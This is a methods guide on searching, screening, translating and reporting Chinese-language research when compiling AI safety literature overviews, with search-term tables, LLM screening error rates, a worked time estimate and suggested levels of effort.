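A common mistake is to search only databases that are mostly in English and then report "no language restrictions". Pilkington, Boshnakova and colleagues (2005), in *"No language restrictions" in database searches*, asked what that phrase meant in reviews based on the medical databases MEDLINE and EMBASE. The phrase is equally uninformative in a review based on Scopus and Web of Science.

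Cochrane's *Technical Supplement to Chapter 4* (2024) has a separate section on national and regional databases. *Physical rehabilitation approaches for the recovery of function and mobility following stroke* (Todhunter-Brown, Sellers and colleagues, 2025) searched one such database, the Chinese Biomedical Literature Database, along with six other sources, and 133 of the 267 studies it included took place in China. Some of those studies were probably in English, so the figure doesn't show how many the review would have missed without the Chinese database.

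*Other limits*, a guide to search methods, advises using language filters only in databases where they work reliably. OpenAlex, for example, has mislabeled the language of most articles in Chinese-language journals.

For other languages, good places to start are CiNii and J-STAGE (Japanese), the Korea Citation Index (Korean) and the HAL archive (French). Each added language requires someone who can read it.

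### Write the search terms

A search should combine a term for AI with a term for the subject. The false matches below are predictions from how each term is normally used, so a compiler should check them against a sample of real results.

| Chinese term | Meaning | Likely false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全 | AI safety or AI security | Network security, data protection, content control |
| 大模型安全 | Large-model safety or security | Data leaks, stolen models, political filtering |
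| 价值对齐 | Value alignment | Management papers on company values |
| 可解释性 | Interpretability or explainability | Medical and financial prediction models |
| 失控 | Loss of control | Vehicles, epidemics, emotions |
| 生存性风险, 存在性风险 | Existential risk | Business survival, existentialist philosophy |
| 强人工智能 | Strong AI, close to "artificial general intelligence" | Legal essays on whether an AI system can commit a crime |
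| 红队测试 | Red-teaming | Tests of ordinary computer networks |

A reasonable first query is (人工智能 OR 大模型 OR 大语言模型) AND (安全 OR 对齐 OR 失控 OR 可解释性 OR 生存性风险 OR 存在性风险). Using 安全 as a separate search term will produce the most noise, but the exact phrase 人工智能安全 would miss a paper that puts a character between "AI" and "safety". 对齐 also needs to be combined with an AI term, and will still bring in papers on matching images or database entries. Authors in Taiwan usually write 人工智慧 for AI, so a search limited to the mainland term would miss their papers.

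A Chinese search query works better when compilers take its terms from a few Chinese papers that should qualify, instead of translating their English terms one by one, as they often do. They can then check that the query finds all of those papers. The papers from the first section of this report make a useful test. Liu and colleagues' title contains 强人工智能 and 安全, and the Fudan paper's title contains 生存性风险. The main title of Weng's paper on AI disasters contains none of the terms in the table, so the query also has to cover abstracts and keywords. A researcher fluent in Chinese could probably write and test the query in a day or two.

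### Screen the results

The most reliable option is to have two fluent readers screen every title and abstract, but it also takes the most time. Reviewers can screen about 60 to 120 papers an hour, according to *Human-Comparable Sensitivity of Large Language Models in Identifying Eligible Studies*, so a search with 3,000 results would take each reader 25 to 50 hours.

A language model can make the first pass much faster, at the risk of rejecting papers that qualify. Studies in medicine give some idea of how often this happens:

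- *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested models on 119,695 records. GPT-4o kept 90.4% of the eligible ones, but only 3.8% of the records it kept were eligible.
- In *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, four models kept between 85% and 94% of eligible papers. They correctly rejected between 80% and 97% of the rest.
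- *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* covers five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of eligible papers in each, while Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, kept between 77% and 89%.

None of these figures is specific to Chinese abstracts, so Qwen's low score doesn't show how well it would screen papers in Chinese, its developers' language. *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?* (Khraisha, Put and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on screening in several languages. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the other models are at least a generation old. Newer ones may do better, but nobody seems to have published an error rate for screening Chinese papers on AI safety.

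Suppose 60 of the 3,000 results are eligible and a model performs as well as GPT-4o did in the 119,695-record test, where it rejected 94.9% of ineligible records. The model would keep about 54 of the eligible papers and 150 ineligible ones. The readers would have about 200 records to check instead of 3,000, but they would miss about six eligible papers.

The usual benchmark for automated screening is finding at least 95% of eligible records, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (Scotti, Young and colleagues, 2025). Few compilers will start with enough eligible Chinese papers to show that a model meets this standard. Even if the model kept every eligible paper in a test set, the set would need 59 of them for 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). It is safer to have the model rank the records and a fluent reader work down the list, well past the point where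 eligible papers stop appearing.

### Translate what the team can't read

Translating every paper in full is rarely worthwhile. Deppe and colleagues suggest asking volunteers for specific help instead, such as checking a study against the inclusion rule or filling in the extraction form. They accept machine translation and AI tools for a first look, but not for deciding whether a study qualifies or for extracting its data.

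The most direct evidence on translating Chinese papers for a review is old. Balk, Chung and colleagues (2013) ran ten medical trial reports in each of five languages through Google Translate for *Data extraction from machine-translated versus original language randomized trial reports*. People who didn't know the language extracted data from the translations, and the team compared their answers with those of fluent readers. For Chinese, most extractors got 22% of the data items wrong, compared with 7% for Spanish. Numerical results were among the weakest items.

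The extractors also couldn't tell when they were wrong. With the Chinese articles, they were 88% accurate when they had little confidence in the translation, but 73% when they had moderate or strong confidence. Ten articles per language is a small sample, and translation software has improved greatly since 2013. But modern translations read more smoothly, which could make errors even harder to notice.

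More recent research mostly covers translation out of English. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Systems for Language Translation of Health Information*, Elliott, Guitard and colleagues (2026) found 19 studies of AI translation of material for patients, all of it from English. Most of the studies recommended that a person correct the result. That is a useful general caution, but it doesn't provide an error rate for translating a Chinese research paper.

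Translation software is cheap. Elliott and colleagues list Google Translate as free, DeepL at up to 81 Canadian dollars a month and ChatGPT at up to 200 US dollars. The larger constraint is the time of someone who can check the translations. Free services may keep the text users enter, so the compiler should check that a CNKI article's licence allows uploading it.

In AI safety papers, the most likely error is translating 安全 as "security" throughout a paper about accidents, or as "safety" throughout one about hacking. Where the meaning is unclear, compilers can write "AI safety/security", as *The State of AI Safety in China* does, and keep the Chinese term in their notes.

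### Find studies published in both languages

Software can remove identical records before screening, but it usually won't match a Chinese article with an English paper about the same study. Their titles and identifiers differ, and the Chinese article may list its authors in Chinese characters.

To find Chinese and English versions of the same work, the compiler first writes all names in the Latin alphabet and looks for papers that share an author and an institution. The compiler then compares grant numbers, datasets, models tested and main results. A shared author isn't proof of a match. Gao Wen, for example, co-wrote two different works, Liu and colleagues' paper and the Peking University survey of alignment. A shared grant number isn't proof either, because one grant can pay for many papers. Where the results match, a fluent reader should check whether the Chinese version adds anything.

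The team also needs a rule for handling Chinese and English versions of the same study. *Blood-invigorating Chinese herbal medicines plus conventional therapy for endometriosis*, a review of Chinese medicine trials, keeps whichever publication is later or of higher quality. In a field overview, that rule would remove the Chinese version whenever the English one came out later. It is better to link the two as one study, count its findings once and cite both versions. A doctoral thesis may need links to several English papers, with only its unpublished chapters counted as new.

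### Extract the findings

An overview that only lists papers needs little more than each paper's topic, method and main result, but one that compares results needs exact numbers, which automated tools extract least reliably. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports that o3 was 75.3% accurate overall on five trials, with more errors in numbers than in text.

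*Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that a single model was about 80% accurate. Accuracy rose to 94% on items where two different models agreed, but performance dropped markedly on non-English texts. Comparing two models' answers is therefore a simple way to find items that need checking, though both could make the same translation error.

Balk and colleagues point out that when information seems to be missing from a translated paper, the translation may be at fault. A compiler should ask a fluent reader to check the original before writing that a Chinese benchmark "does not report how it chose its questions."

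A fluent reader still needs to test the search terms, decide whether a paper is about safety or security, make the final decision on whether to include it, match versions in two languages, and check any number or quotation the overview uses. Deppe and colleagues accept one person for the simple question of whether a study is a randomized trial, but want two for other eligibility decisions and for data extraction, ideally including one who knows the subject. For AI safety, one reader could decide whether a document is a research paper about AI, and two should decide whether it fits the overview's scope.

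### Report the search

Reviewers often don't report whether they translated non-English studies. Scotti and colleagues examined 2,271 reviews from three publishers with fairly high standards. In about a quarter, the reviewers included and translated non-English studies, and in 12% they said they hadn't translated any. In the remaining 64%, it was unclear whether they had.

PRISMA, the most widely used reporting standard for systematic reviews, calls for reviewers to describe how they translated articles. A compiler should also publish the Chinese search terms in characters, the search date, the number of results from each database, and who screened them. If a model rejected records, the compiler should give its name, version, and rule for rejection. Of the 96 reviews in Scotti and colleagues' sample that let software exclude records, 57 didn't state that rule.

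When papers remain unread because nobody on the team knows the language, Cochrane's handbook tells reviewers to list them as "awaiting classification" rather than excluded. *Other limits* also allows a review to exclude such papers if it lists the potentially relevant ones. Either list takes little effort to make and lets a later team continue the work.

### A worked example

*Systematic review of traditional Chinese medicine in treatment of dizziness* included ten studies, all in Chinese. The team translated them with Google Translate, and two academics reviewed the translations.

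The record counts in the table are real, but the hours are illustrative. They assume that two people do every step except removing duplicates and translating. They also assume the screening rate of 60 to 120 papers an hour and one hour per translation, which is what Balk and colleagues' assistant generally needed for a Chinese article. Removing duplicates is assumed to take one hour in total. For each paper, each person is assumed to spend 15 minutes on the full text, 30 minutes checking any translation and one hour on extraction.

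| Step | Records at start | Removed | Left | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 326 | 24 | 302 | 1 |
| Screen titles and abstracts | 302 | 255 | 47 | 5–10 |
| Assess full texts | 47 | 37 | 10 | 23.5 |
| Translate | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Check translations | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Extract | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 326 | 316 | 10 | 69.5–74.5 |

That is about seven hours for each paper included. The largest groups excluded at the full-text stage were 14 studies of the wrong patients and nine trial register entries. Language was not a reason for exclusion.

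Full-text assessment takes the most time, which is a good reason to have a fluent reader on the team. If all 47 full texts were in Chinese and nobody could read them, translating the other 37 would add 37 hours at the 2013 rate. Current software would translate them much faster, but someone would still have to check the translations.

A search on AI safety would probably lose even more papers at the first step, because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Extraction might take less time, since most field overviews record only a few facts about each paper.

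### Three levels of effort

Someone compiling an overview can choose how much of this work to do, as long as the overview's claims don't go beyond what that work supports. The estimates of effort below are rough.

| Level | Work | Cost | Claims it permits | Claims it doesn't permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated English-only limit | State the rule in the methods and the abstract | Under an hour | What English-language research covers | Anything about the world's research, or China's as a whole |
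| Check against China reports | Compare the list with Concordia AI's database, its newsletter and ChinAI | Two to five days | That the overview includes the well-known Chinese work these sources cover | That a topic has no research in Chinese |
| Full bilingual search | Search CNKI or Wanfang with a co-author who reads Chinese | Tens to hundreds of hours, plus database access | What the searched databases contain in Chinese, including apparent gaps | Anything about unsearched sources or other languages |

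A few of the reviews that Scotti and colleagues sampled accepted only English studies but used machine translation to estimate how much excluding other languages might matter. Compilers of AI safety overviews could do the same with a small sample of non-English papers.

For most technical overviews, the check against China reports is the best use of time. If Concordia AI's database kept growing by 18 papers a month after 2024, it had about 650 entries by the end of September 2026. Reading their titles and abstracts would take 5 to 11 hours. The rest of the time would go on checking the missing papers against the inclusion rule and following up Chinese-language reports mentioned in the newsletters.

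In a full bilingual search, the person who reads the Chinese papers should normally be an author of the overview. Deppe and colleagues recommend acknowledging translators by name and reserving authorship for people who contribute substantially to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data. Someone who writes the Chinese query, judges the papers and explains what they mean has made that kind of contribution.

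A limitation statement for an overview at the middle level could read as follows, with invented dates and numbers:

> We searched arXiv and Scopus in English on 1 September 2026. We did not search CNKI or any other Chinese-language database. We compared our list with Concordia AI's database of frontier safety papers and added 14 papers that met our inclusion rule. The appendix lists six potentially relevant reports in Chinese that we could not assess. This overview does not show how much AI safety research exists in Chinese or other non-English languages, and readers should not use it to compare countries' total output.

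An English-only overview would leave out the sentences about Concordia AI and the unread reports. A bilingual overview would replace the second sentence with one naming the Chinese databases, search terms and readers. It would also limit the final warning to the languages and sources its search didn't cover.

### Does the extra work repay its cost?

Many compilers will object that time spent on non-English work could go to reading more English papers, which make up most of the technical field. Medical research offers some support for this. Balk and colleagues encouraged reviewers to try machine translation, but concluded that leaving out non-English articles would be "equally reasonable" given the risk of errors.

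The objection is strongest for a survey of technical methods, where much of the Chinese work is already in English. A full bilingual search could take weeks and add very little. The check against China reports is enough for such a survey, as long as the compiler doesn't describe the result as a survey of the world's research.

The case for searching only in English is weaker for an overview of regulation, expert opinion or tests of models in Chinese. The effect of a language limit depends on the subject in medicine too. *The inclusion of reports of randomised trials* found substantial bias in reviews of complementary medicine that left out studies in other languages, but no apparent bias in reviews of conventional treatments. An overview that compares countries also needs a bilingual search, because the papers it would otherwise miss could change its main result.

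When the likely benefit of a full search is unclear, a pilot can help the compiler decide whether to do one. A fluent reader could screen 200 randomly chosen results from a CNKI search in about two to three hours. If eight were eligible and not already covered in English, a search with 3,000 results would contain about 120 such papers (3,000 × 4%), enough to justify a full search for most purposes. If none were, the compiler could reasonably stop but couldn't claim that no such papers exist, because finding none in 200 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%, or about 45 papers.

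Compilers would also save effort by sharing their work. Cochrane asks reviewers to send in their translations so that later teams can use them. A published list of screened Chinese papers on AI safety, with the reason for including or excluding each one, would save the next compiler most of the time needed to repeat the search.
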